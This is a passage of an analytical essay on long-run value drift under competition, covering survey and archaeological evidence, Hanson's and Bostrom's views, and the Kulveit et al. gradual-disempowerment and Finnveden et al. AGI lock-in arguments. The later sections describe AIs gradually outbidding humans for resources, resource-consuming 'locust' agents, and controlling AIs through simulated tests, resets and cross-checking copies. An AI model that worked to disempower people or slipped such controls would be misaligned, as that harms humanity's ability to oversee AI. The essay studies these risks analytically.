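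If values follow a steady trend, the measured rate of change is the same over any interval. If they follow a random walk, an interval four times as long brings only twice the change, so the rate halves. If a pull toward a centre has already stopped them from drifting further, an interval four times as long brings no extra change, so the rate falls to a quarter. On a graph of rate against interval with logarithmic axes, the slopes for these three cases are 0, −0.5 and −1 respectively.

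*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012) made this comparison for human material culture and for biological traits, and in both, rates fell as the interval lengthened. The statistical model has two slopes, about −0.6 and −0.8, which lie between those of a random walk and a bounded process and are far from that of a steady trend. With a slope of −0.6, total change grows as the interval to the power 0.4. Lengthening the interval from 40 years to 10,000 would then multiply the change by about 9, compared with 250 for a steady trend.

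These figures are only suggestive, because they describe artefacts rather than values and pool many kinds of object instead of following one tradition. Measurement errors also inflate rates over short intervals, and archaeologists may be more likely to report a quick change than a century without change. The study does cast doubt on a common kind of evidence that culture has accelerated. Older remains usually come with longer intervals, so the apparent acceleration of material culture towards the present could be partly an effect of measurement. Hanson assumes in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that culture has kept pace with technology and the economy. The acceleration of economic growth has separate support, but the archaeological record does not by itself show that culture accelerated with it.

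### Evidence from surveys

The World Values Survey measures values more directly, by questioning random samples of adults in countries around the world. *Emancipating Sexuality* used the survey's first five waves, from 1981 to 2008, to compare between 81 and 93 societies. It reports a trend towards "emancipative values", broadly support for personal freedom and equal opportunity. The sixth wave, from 2011 to 2014, continued the trend.

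*Worldwide divergence of values* used 40 questions from the same survey to test whether countries were becoming more alike. For each question, it put countries' average answers on a common scale and measured their spread at successive dates. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions, and the median correlation between date and spread was a modest 0.28. This is some evidence against Hanson's later claim that the world is merging into a single culture, although his claim is mainly about elites and the survey covers whole populations.

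Countries would drift apart in this way if they took independent random steps, or if they moved in the same direction at different speeds. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural difference, supports the second explanation for at least part of the change. It describes analyses by the political scientist Christian Welzel in which emancipative values rose in almost every nation, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. If the steps had been independent and random, these values would have fallen in about as many nations as they rose.

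But the survey began in 1981, so it covers less than two human generations, and a trend over so short a time may continue, stop or reverse. Nau, in *Notes on the random walk model*, explains that the obvious estimate of a trend in a random walk is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps. This estimate ignores the values in between and is very sensitive to the starting date. In a one-dimensional version of the model above, an observer would need 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, before a trend of a tenth of a unit per generation was two standard errors from zero. The surveys show that values can move measurably within a lifetime and that many nations can move together, but not where values will be in a thousand years.

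### Technology and the economy as causes

Garfinkel began his thread by arguing that no one chose the changes of the last ten thousand years, in which farming replaced hunting and gathering, states became more complex, slavery became common, disease spread and social hierarchies hardened. On his account, technology and economic conditions changed, and to a significant degree values followed. People did not first become less egalitarian or more attached to settled life and then take up farming as a result. He guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC.

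Values change through selection among societies. The available technology makes some kinds of society more likely to arise and last. Over a few centuries, chance may matter more, but over thousands of years the societies that suit the technology become typical.

A participant offered vegetarianism as a counterexample. For centuries it has been far more common in India than in southern China, though the climate and crops are fairly similar. Garfinkel accepted that nearly random differences can be important and lasting, and added that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for over a thousand years. He still thought technology explains more over longer periods, but said random change might matter more if selection weakened. Hanson later came to think selection has already weakened.

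Researchers have found random change in some parts of culture. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, studied first names, archaeological pottery and the earlier patents that new patent applications draw on. In all three, a few variants were extremely common and most were rare, in proportions that a simple model of random drift reproduces. They concluded that many choices are "value-neutral", meaning that people do not choose variants for their merits. This supports the idea that culture can drift without a cause, but a family could lose far more by giving up its attitude to work or to strangers than by calling a son Oliver instead of Jack.

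Welzel tested whether changes in wealth lead to changes in values or the reverse, using data from 49 nations. According to *Cultures and Persons*, growth in wealth and growth in emancipative values each predicted the other. This partly supports Garfinkel, but it also suggests that values affect wealth. Many nations had no data for the early survey waves, so Welzel estimated their scores by extending each nation's later rate of change backwards. These estimates are smoother than real scores would have been, which weakens any conclusion about which change came first.

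Hanson's own account of history is closer to Garfinkel's than to a random walk. He told Grace that values change because the environment changes and brings new selection pressures. He also sees rich societies partly returning to foragers' habits, as they would if values were pulled towards a centre. If Hanson is right about this return, human nature has kept some influence on values through ten thousand years of farming, and the random walk in his 2018 post poorly describes the largest value change he discusses.

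The future could still be bad by present standards. If values follow circumstances, their centre moves when circumstances change, and the cheap copying of minds would change circumstances at least as much as farming did. Garfinkel thinks AI could conceivably lead to a future that people today would find alienating and bad. He also says he disagrees with the main thesis of Hanson's post, for a reason that concerns biology.

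### Human biology as a limit

Garfinkel argues that human biology at least biases people very strongly towards certain values, and that AI systems need not share those biases. Anyone who fears that future agents will have very different and bad values therefore has reason to worry about AI in particular. Developers can also retrain an AI or change its design, while parents must work with roughly the same human nature in every generation.

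Hanson replies that anthropology shows how varied human values can be. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* he reports that most people who answered him presume that future humans must share far more of our values than AIs would, and that they "can't explain much about why". Biology is at least part of an explanation. People in every known culture raise children, form friendships and feel pain, and a mind without a human body or childhood might do none of these. Human values can vary widely and still stay within limits, as adult heights do.

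Aaronson told Hanson that talk of a random point in the space of values means little until someone specifies how likely each point is. He said the values that matter are those of the AIs people will probably build, and these AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Hanson suggested dividing the space of possible minds into a part where values converge from many starting points and a part where they wander. Many people assume that humans are in the first part and AIs are in the second. Hanson thinks that AIs will at least begin on the same path as humans.

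A shared starting point offers less security than he suggests. In the model, a random walker that starts at the centre is 100 units away after 10,000 steps, while one that starts 50 units away but has a 1 per cent pull towards the centre ends up about 7 units from it. The long-run distance depends on the pull, and training on human writing shows only where AIs start.

Hanson's remark about genetic engineering and ems is a better argument. Biology limits human values only while humans keep their biology. If people redesign their children or edit their own emulated brains, the limit weakens whether or not anyone builds another kind of AI. The same is true of Bostrom's uploads, which swap mental modules. So Hanson is right that values could eventually drift as far without AI as with it. AI could still cause that much drift far sooner, so someone deciding what to do this century has reason to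 treat the two futures differently.

### What people of the past would accept

Values seem to have moved less far if people of the past would have approved of the change. In Lantz's paraphrase, Mowshowitz told Hanson that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian brought to the present would be shocked at first but would then see a lot of good in it. Mowshowitz thought most people of the past would, on reflection, endorse most present values, including the rejection of slavery. Carlsmith likewise suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks or hunter-gatherers would be on reflection, even leaving aside modern wealth.

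Hanson answered by listing what the ancients would object to in modern life. People no longer worship the old gods or respect family lineage. They talk back to authority, indulge themselves, are more promiscuous, and put romance before duty to their families. Many ancients would also dislike how people command and destroy nature. Mowshowitz replied that most of the old rules served prosperity and social order, and that a Greek who worshipped Apollo for practical benefits would stop if he learned there were none. Hanson agreed that some attitudes suit their circumstances, but said most people do not regard their attitudes to marriage, children, nation or war as means to something else.

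Nobody can test how a person from the past would judge the present, and the result would be hard to interpret. Aaronson mentioned a novel by Rebecca Goldstein that brings Plato into the modern world, and thought the real Plato might find modern life ordinary after a decade. That could be because he had been persuaded or because people get used to wherever they live. Hanson suggested that people might come to approve of most strange futures if they lived in them long enough. If so, their approval would not show that values had stayed close.

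What people value depends on their wealth, mood and power, as well as on what they know. Giving a Greek landowner more information might change his mind about slavery, and so might taking away his land. Anyone who says what he would "really" endorse on reflection has to choose the conditions under which he reflects, and will probably base that choice on present values.

Mowshowitz also said he would be mostly content if a civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC filled the galaxy, and he felt the same about most past human societies. Hanson asked whether most random futures should then be good too. Mowshowitz said no, because he attributed the result to particular features of biological humans. His judgement is one person's intuition, but it fits bounded value drift better than unbounded drift, because he still recognises most of what he cares about across four thousand years, or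 about 160 generations.

### How much of the claim the evidence supports

Good evidence supports Hanson's claim that values change and that no generation has yet stopped them from changing. The surveys record change within a lifetime in almost every nation with data, and the move from foraging to farming altered how most people lived and what they admired. Hanson also has good reason to say that argument caused only part of this change, since wealth and technology account for much of it.

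The claim that values can drift without limit has much weaker support. The artefact data lie between a random walk and a bounded process, and Hanson's story of farmers' descendants returning to foragers' habits implies that something pulls values back toward earlier ones. For humans with roughly their present biology, values are at least as likely to stay within a wide range as to drift endlessly. The evidence does not extend to minds that can redesign themselves, because none have existed for long enough to study.

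Bostrom's argument requires only that values move far enough for play, or consciousness itself, to disappear. A small change in that direction could be enough. Whether this happens depends less on how far values move than on which traits competition rewards.

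## What competition would keep and what it would remove

A trait can survive competition because it helps those who have it to multiply, because it comes with something else that helps them, or because it barely hinders them. In the conversation with Grace that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson said that many human values have a function and should last for that reason. Others are "spandrels", by-products that selection never favoured directly, and he asked whether people fear losing any such values. Bostrom also worries about useful values, since a value can lose its function when circumstances change. Judging whether competition would keep something people prize therefore requires knowing what it does for those who have it and whether anything else could do the same using fewer resources.

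### Consciousness

Consciousness is the hardest case, because nobody knows what it does. If every mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, competition cannot remove consciousness without also removing intelligence. If consciousness depends on some special feature of brains, engineers may find a more efficient design that lacks it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, regards the question as open. He points out that even agents who cared only about growth would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so their world would contain a great deal of intelligence and perhaps of consciousness. He is less hopeful about pleasure, though it may accompany agents getting what they want.

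Hanson told Grace that there is not much to say about consciousness, because nobody will ever see physical proof of it. But he argued that if customers want assistants, cooks and drivers who have experiences, they will pay more for them, and he guessed at least 5 per cent more. The easiest way to make an AI seem conscious might be to make it conscious. Grace thought people might prefer servants who felt nothing.

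Even if Hanson is right about the customers, their preference protects consciousness only where it adds less than 5 per cent to the price. Customers cannot check whether a system is conscious, so they would pay the same for a good imitation. In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, most of the buyers are other systems, which need only a correct answer and have no reason to pay extra for a conscious arithmetic module.

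### Play and leisure

Hanson responds to the drudgery scenario by arguing that play is useful. Creatures learn by playing, and minds that do difficult and varied work need to experiment. Workers who never played would then do worse work, so competition would not favour them.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that ems will work for most of their waking hours, because selection favours people who like to work. Their inner life stays human. They can be hopeful, ashamed, tired or proud, and they have friends and lovers. They spend their leisure in excellent virtual reality, free of hunger and disease. Many are copies that another em makes for a task of a few hours, after which they end or retire to a slower, cheaper speed.

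Such copies make it hard to say how much leisure ems have. Suppose an em relaxes for ten hours and then splits into 100 copies that each work for ten hours. Every copy starts work rested and remembers a pleasant day, but 1,000 of the 1,010 hours the group lives through are work.

Copying also weakens the argument from learning. Every human generation plays because each child has to learn for itself, but a copied mind already knows what its original learned. If one em spends twenty years on play and study, and a million copies then work for two years each, play and study take up about 0.001 per cent of the total time lived. The share would be larger if the copies had to keep learning because jobs kept changing. But in the slow, stable age that Hanson foresaw in 2009, there would be less to learn, and so less need for play.

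### Art and costly display

One explanation of art is that people make it to show off. Prospect's *Waste is good* (1999), an essay by an evolutionary psychologist, argues that wasteful sexual display is at the root of culture, consciousness and modern consumerism. It begins with headphones priced at £9,652 that, to most ears, sound little better than a £25 pair. The waste makes the display convincing because only someone with money to spare can afford it, just as only a healthy peacock can drag a huge tail around.

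If this is right, future minds might keep dancing and composing to show their abilities, even if neither activity were otherwise useful. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. First, many of the showiest displays in nature come from sexual selection, but uploads would reproduce by copying themselves and would not need to attract mates. Second, uploads might have easier ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly could certify its abilities without watching it perform. Third, many extravagant displays have little value in themselves, and future ones might be similar. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying vast amounts of their own wealth, and macho posturing can lead to gang violence.

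The point about auditing is the most damaging of these because it also applies to minds that want to impress employers or allies instead of mates. But an auditor needs a standard to test against, and nobody can write one for originality in advance. Someone who wants an original mind may still have to ask for a sample of its work. That leaves room for creative display, though the sample could be a circuit design or a song.

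Others hope beauty will survive because it is simply good function, as in a gazelle built for running. Carlsmith doubts this, because missiles and factories are also built for a purpose and he does not find them very beautiful.

### Friendship

Future agents will probably still need to cooperate, which is the best reason to expect friendship to last. Hanson thinks AIs will want others to like them for much the same reasons that people do. Carlsmith gives some weight to the idea that competition rewards love and friendship by rewarding cooperation, but adds that competition gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak.

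Agents could also cooperate without being friends. People rely on affection and loyalty partly because they cannot read each other's intentions or guarantee that they will keep a promise. Agents who could inspect each other's motives and make them permanent, as Bostrom imagines, would get the benefits of trust without years of shared meals and favours. Inspection could therefore replace friendship, as it could replace display. Ems would inherit the capacity for friendship from their human originals, and would keep it at least until somebody found workers who cooperated as well without it.

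### Variety and legacies

Hanson has two more general replies to Bostrom. One is that larger economies hold more variety, as a city can support instrument makers that a village could not. If one person in a million loves the lute, a population of 8 billion includes 8,000 lute lovers and a population of 8 trillion includes 8 million. An activity can therefore become a smaller part of life overall and still have more followers than ever. But where wages are near subsistence, lute playing lasts only if it leaves players enough time to earn a living or if someone rich pays for it.

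The other reply is that early choices persist as legacies because people build later things around them. Hanson told Grace that AIs will inherit human quarrels, such as the one between Plato and Aristotle, and will carry them on forever with real feeling. Inefficient features can survive for a long time if they are expensive to replace. Suppose that replacing one costs a group half its wealth but raises its growth from 9 to 10 per cent a period. After 76 periods, the group overtakes those who kept the feature, and it then stays ahead. Legacies are more likely to last if they are only slightly inefficient, or if nobody can abandon them alone, as with a shared language.

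Hanson allows for something similar in his blog post *On Evolved Values* (2021). He writes that there may be many stable outcomes, including some in which the behaviour that maximises reproduction also serves other values. But such an outcome may be hard to maintain, and it could itself drift.

Hanson's main argument in the post is that, in a varied and changing world, a mind that knew it simply wanted more descendants could find better ways to get them than one that relied, as people do now, on a jumble of habits and desires. He concludes that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will directly and consciously want descendants of their own. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. He thinks it would hold even under a world government that controlled reproduction, because selection would then favour whoever was best at winning the government's approval.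 People may still decide to use what they have to pursue other values, he says, but they must accept that tendencies like theirs will be "a declining fraction of future behavior".

### A model with two types

To see how fast that fraction would decline, suppose a leisured type begins with 99 per cent of all wealth and an industrious type with 1 per cent. The leisured type spends part of its income on play, and its wealth grows by 9 per cent a period. The industrious type reinvests the same part of its own income, and its wealth grows by 10 per cent. After *n* periods, the ratio of leisured to industrious wealth is 99 × (1.09/1.10)ⁿ.

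The two are equal after about 503 periods. The leisured type is down to 1 per cent when (1.10/1.09)ⁿ reaches 99², or 9,801, which gives

*n* = ln 9,801 / ln(1.10/1.09) ≈ 1,006.

By then its wealth has grown about 4.5 × 10³⁷ times, and it has not become poorer in any period.

But growth on that scale may be impossible, because the whole economy would have to become about 4 × 10³⁹ times larger. The next table shows who owns what if growth stops earlier.

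| Limit on total wealth, as a multiple of the start | Periods until the limit | Leisured share at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 240 | 92% |
| 10²⁰ | 525 | 45% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 1,015 | 1% |

If the limit on total wealth is low, the leisured type still owns nearly everything when growth ends. It can keep that share for as long as the resources last if property is secure from then on. Otherwise, the industrious type can keep gaining at its expense. If total wealth stays at 10⁹ times its starting level and the ratio between the types keeps shifting at the old rate, the leisured type's wealth shrinks for the first time, but it does not fall below its original level until about period 2,770.

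The result depends heavily on the gap between the growth rates. If the leisured type grew by 9.9 per cent instead of 9, its share would take about 10,100 periods to fall from 99 per cent to 1. If play improved its work enough to raise its growth from 9 to 10 per cent, as Hanson's argument about learning suggests it might, its share would not fall at all.

The model also assumes that nobody changes type. If 1 per cent of industrious wealth passed to heirs who take up leisure in each period, industrious wealth would grow by only 8.9 per cent, since 1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089, and would never overtake leisured wealth. If instead 1 per cent of leisured wealth passed to industrious heirs, the decline would take less than half as long. Small differences in how well each type passes on its way of life therefore matter as much as the cost of play.

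Finally, the leisured type never reacts. It spends the same part of its income for a thousand periods while it watches its share shrink.

### Patience as a defence

An agent that cares about the far future could do better by investing as heavily as its most ruthless rival while the competition lasts, and spending its wealth on what it values afterwards. In the model, the majority would then also grow by 10 per cent per period. With a limit of 10²⁰, growth would end after about 483 periods, and the majority would still own 99 per cent of everything, rather than 45 per cent. If all agents behaved like this, competition would no longer favour some values over others.

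Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, made this argument in 2012 about the race to settle space. He compared a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives with one that only wants to spread. The first can expand at full speed until it has claimed the last galaxies within reach, and only then start to create happy lives. Its probes need extra instructions for that later stage, but these add very little to the data a probe needs anyway. If they slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. Even this handicap would be decisive over an infinite distance, but the race is finite because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach.

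This challenges Bostrom's assumption that less single-minded agents would arrive too late. Hanson largely agreed with Shulman, replying that a group that held much of the early frontier could end up with much of the unspent resources if it first competed as aggressively as everyone else. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

In *Why might the future be good* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applies the idea to competition in general. He argues that evolution favours patience, not selfishness as such. People have reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves whatever they want for the future, but patient investors end up with more of the wealth, and people who care about the future may have more children to influence it. Wishes about one's own near future eventually lose their influence. Christiano thinks the wishes that last are mostly altruistic,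 and he expects a future much more altruistic than the present.

Christiano also has to explain why history does not look like this. Animals follow short-range drives and do not reason backwards from distant goals. Humans reason better but pass on their values badly. The founder of a charity, for example, has to hire staff, and over generations the staff's values bring the charity's values back towards those of the general population. Christiano expects both obstacles to shrink if people can build successors that plan ahead and share their makers' values.

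This defence protects a person's aims better than their way of life. A lawyer who dances for two hours today still loses business to one who does not. The argument helps someone who wants the distant future to be full of dancing and is willing to go without it until then. Carlsmith's example of a security guard shows how such a person could avoid the drudgery too. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work of protecting what the parents value. Similarly, if tireless machines did the competing, human values might direct the future even after human labour had become worthless.

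The argument also qualifies Hanson's prediction about descendants who value only descendants. While competition lasts, an agent that wants offspring for their own sake behaves just like one that wants them as a means to a happy universe. Selection acts on behaviour, so it cannot favour either agent until the second starts spending resources on making the universe happy. Hanson's prediction is therefore strongest if competition never ends, while an end to competition would most favour Christiano's.

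### Why patience may not be enough

A commenter on Christiano's post doubted that people could build patient agents with stable values in time, and suggested that such agents might survive if they ruled alone but be too inefficient to compete with other designs. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle this at more than 50 per cent, but not 90. He was less worried about rivals who cannot reason about the future, because he thought they would be weak in the long run unless they won an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else.

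Keeping values stable also takes resources, and Carlsmith points out that agents who do not mind what their successors value can save those resources. If preventing drift took one percentage point off growth, a careful type would grow by 9 per cent and a careless type by 10, and the careful majority's share would shrink just as the leisured majority's did.

Other handicaps come from the values themselves. An agent with scruples will not lie or steal to win, and one that cares about biological humans has to protect their frail bodies. If the most competitive strategy involves a great deal of suffering, an agent that hates suffering cannot copy it without causing much of what it wanted to avoid. This last case matters most for Bostrom's drudgery scenario, since a billion years of joyless work by conscious beings would be a great harm to accept for the sake of a good ending.

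Carlsmith worries most about agents he calls "locusts", which want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and have no further purpose. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. An agent that wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips would not, because it would have nothing left to make them from. Two agents with a use for resources could therefore agree to stop wasting them, if they could trust each other to keep the agreement, but a locust would refuse because consuming resources is its goal.

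Patience also works only if there is a safe time to stop competing. An agent that begins to spend on happy lives has less left for weapons, and a locust neighbour may notice its weakness. Much depends on whether defence is easier than attack across interstellar distances. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that it is, but he does not share their confidence.

He concludes that good values may well be at a disadvantage in important ways, but he does not assume that a world of locusts would be worthless. Besides intelligence, it might contain a changing variety of creatures and strategies, and he compares it to nature today, which some people dislike and others regard as a mixture of good and bad. Christiano is less optimistic about unguided competition. He doubts that any law of nature makes productive people happy, and without one he sees no particular reason an economy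 wouldn't fill up with minds that "crave survival but experience no joy". That is a problem for Hanson's 2009 assurance that adapted descendants will be basically happy.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) presents a version of Bostrom's worry that doesn't depend on ems or a race through space. It argues that people could lose control of their civilisation through many small steps, without a sudden takeover by AI. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. In the United States, about 60 per cent of economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. If AI does the work more cheaply, employers have less reason to pay people, who then have less money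 to spend and less influence over what firms produce.

States face similar pressures. A government funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. Firms that grow rich by replacing workers can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. As in Bostrom's argument, states and firms that hold back lose out to those that don't.

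Ideas compete for followers, and harmful ones often spread. But a belief that ruined its followers usually disappeared when their community failed, which limited how harmful a successful belief could be. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AIs could remove this limit by creating and spreading ideas among themselves. Selection among ideas could then remain strong but no longer depend on whether humans survive. Hanson's theory of cultural drift, by contrast, says that selection among human cultures has become too weak.

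In the milder of the paper's two outcomes, people grow richer while their share of wealth and influence falls, as happens to the leisured type in the model. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever while their cultures have little influence over the states they live in. This is a reason to be cautious about Hanson's reply on variety, because an activity can gain followers while those followers lose any say over its future. In the more severe outcome, AIs outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford necessities.

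The step from the mild outcome to the severe one is the least certain part of the argument. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, said he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not live on a small income from their property forever. He expects a long and comfortable period first, then danger once the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource runs short. Letting a few people live on an acre of land might then look criminally wasteful, if the same acre could support millions of virtual beings. Duvenaud also mentions the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. By his account they ended up only a little poorer, so the example is much better evidence that humans would lose relative position than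 that they would lose everything.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises the more basic objection that scenarios of this kind include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. They show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised against changes that threatened them. Expectations also affect what happens. If enough depositors believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, fear of losing control to AI could produce mass movements, new laws or violent conflict long before anyone had lost control. A steady trend might then branch, reverse or break off suddenly.

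This is a serious objection to any forecast of smooth change, including the two-type model, in which the losing side does nothing for a thousand periods. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that each system would help to undermine efforts to resist in the others. But they don't give an example of resistance succeeding or say how strong it would need to be. Jedlička shows that people will probably fight back, but not that they will win, and he expects the conflict itself to be among the most serious disruptions.

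Strikes and tax revolts work because employers need labor and governments need taxes. If AI removes those needs, opposition that could have succeeded early may fail later. Duvenaud adds that millions of people without jobs would have far more time to protest, and that governments might respond by restricting their freedom to do so.

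## Whether values could be held steady, and at what price

Bostrom's remedy requires a power that keeps to its purpose for far longer than most states have lasted. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it. Anyone who hopes to prevent value drift permanently needs a lock-in, an arrangement that keeps particular values or institutions in power for a very long time. They also have to explain why the lock-in would not fail as those regimes did.

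### How a lock-in would work

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence would remove the usual causes of institutional collapse. They define this as AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With it, people could build an institution that pursued almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible and say little about whether anyone will do it.

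The founders would begin by recording their values in more detail than writing allows. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was an emulation of a founder or an AI that had discussed many borderline cases with the founders. Computers could also keep that mind intact. Suppose damage changes a given digit in 1 per cent of copies between inspections, and a computer then restores the digit most copies agree on. With three copies, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. With eleven, it is wrong less than once in two billion. This assumes that copies fail independently, but a meteor would destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread its copies across the Earth and later across space.

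Even a perfect copy has to learn about a changed world before it can apply its values there. Human values seem to be mixed up with everything else people know, so learning can shift them, and the same may be true of AIs. To limit this, the institution could wake a fresh copy of the stored mind for each hard case and tell it only what it needs to know. Suppose the founders required citizens to decide matters by vote, and 10,000 years later citizens can copy themselves, so someone must decide whether each copy gets a vote. Officials could wake a hundred copies of the stored mind and give them the arguments in different orders. If nearly all reach the same answer, it becomes the ruling. If they split, the institution could pick an option that is safe but not ideal, and keep its other AIs away from the question.

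AIs would also carry out the rulings. Supervisors could test them in simulated crises, reset them often to a state that had passed earlier tests, and have less experienced copies check their work. Since these AIs could run the army, the power stations and the civil service, a mutiny or general strike by humans would no longer threaten the institution. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power of similar strength, or escaping into space.

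Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage and defence. They are less sure that anyone can build loyal AIs and keep them loyal, because they cannot show that they have ruled out every source of drift. Aliens might also be stronger, usable energy will eventually run out, and a single software flaw might disable a highly centralised world. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. Lasting a few million years on Earth would be easier, because a society could do so by stagnating completely.

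The argument assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so the mechanism explains how a singleton could last but not how one would arise.

Hanson's doubts are more about government than technology. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that current forms of government seem less competent and accountable at larger scales, that people would resist a world government, and that one created soon probably would not last. He adds that futarchy, his betting-market system, might make a world government far more competent. He therefore doesn't think lasting control is impossible, and he worries that someone will achieve it and use it to serve bad values.

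Complete stability would have drawbacks even if it worked. To avoid drift, an institution could ban any line of thought that might change its AIs' minds, and Finnveden and colleagues note that even incoherent values could survive if nobody made progress in philosophy. Minds restricted in this way would be worse off, and a founder's moral mistake would last as long as the institution did. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it may be better to allow change only from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. This would stop selection and random drift but leave room for argument. The institution would still need to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. The hundred judges help only partly, because a bad argument can persuade every copy of the same mind.

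### Three routes to a chosen future

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Assadi describes three conditions that might prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

In response to the historical trend that Bostrom cites in favour of a singleton, Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time Earth can still support life. Countries might hand over power voluntarily, or one might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. Assadi points out that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15, and suggests that a similar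 acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95. If that country outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, its share would reach only about 76 per cent, though this might still be enough for conquest.

Separate parties can sometimes cooperate without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered fishing spots, drew lots for them, and moved one spot along each day so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. They policed the system themselves. Governments have also agreed to limit the gases that damage the ozone layer.

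Technology might extend such agreements to powers that distrust each other. States could deposit large sums that they would lose if they cheated, or jointly build robots to enforce a treaty. But each side would have to trust the shared robots. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote nuclear inspection software that looked legitimate but contained a hidden trick. The winning program made an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, which would let a state claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

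A society with strong enough defences could keep its values without anyone else's agreement. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands may have kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly isolate groups of galaxies. Nobody knows whether advanced technology will favour defence before then.

Assadi does not estimate how likely each condition is, but gives a formula for combining a reader's own estimates:

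P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

If each factor is one half, the minimum is 12.5 per cent. Equal factors bring the minimum below 1 per cent only if each is under about 21.5 per cent. That requires nearly 80 per cent confidence that each route would succeed, even if the earlier ones had failed. The true probability could still be much higher than the minimum, because a world government might exist and fail to control competition.

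Assadi also sees a difficulty for anyone who wants to act on such numbers. The more a person believes that competition overrides human decisions, the less reason they have to expect a decision to stop it.

### The dangers Bostrom sees

Bostrom's 2005 note on singletons lists their disadvantages. The greatest is that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation. When a single state adopts a disastrous economic system, its rivals overtake it, some of its people emigrate, foreign inventions reach it, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so none of this could happen. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies, but the rulers of a bad one would have little reason to do so. Some kinds of singleton would also add costly layers of bureaucracy, and an attempt to create one by force could start a war.

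The economist Bryan Caplan had already warned against the same combination in a post on Econlib (2005). He argued that totalitarian states last only if they find loyal successors, and that successors lose faith when they see that people elsewhere live better. He therefore feared any technology that would solve the succession problem and any movement towards world government, both of which a lock-in run by AIs would involve.

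The evidence on succession is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues report Caplan's view that it was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also mention an analysis by the futurist Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only four more years. Most dictators evidently fall for other reasons, but these include coups and revolts, which loyal AIs could prevent too, so the analysis offers limited reassurance about the future.

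### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a separate reason to want stronger institutions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Atomic bombs might have been one, but they turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. If glass, metal and a battery had been enough, a few angry people could have destroyed city after city.

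Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems. People also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

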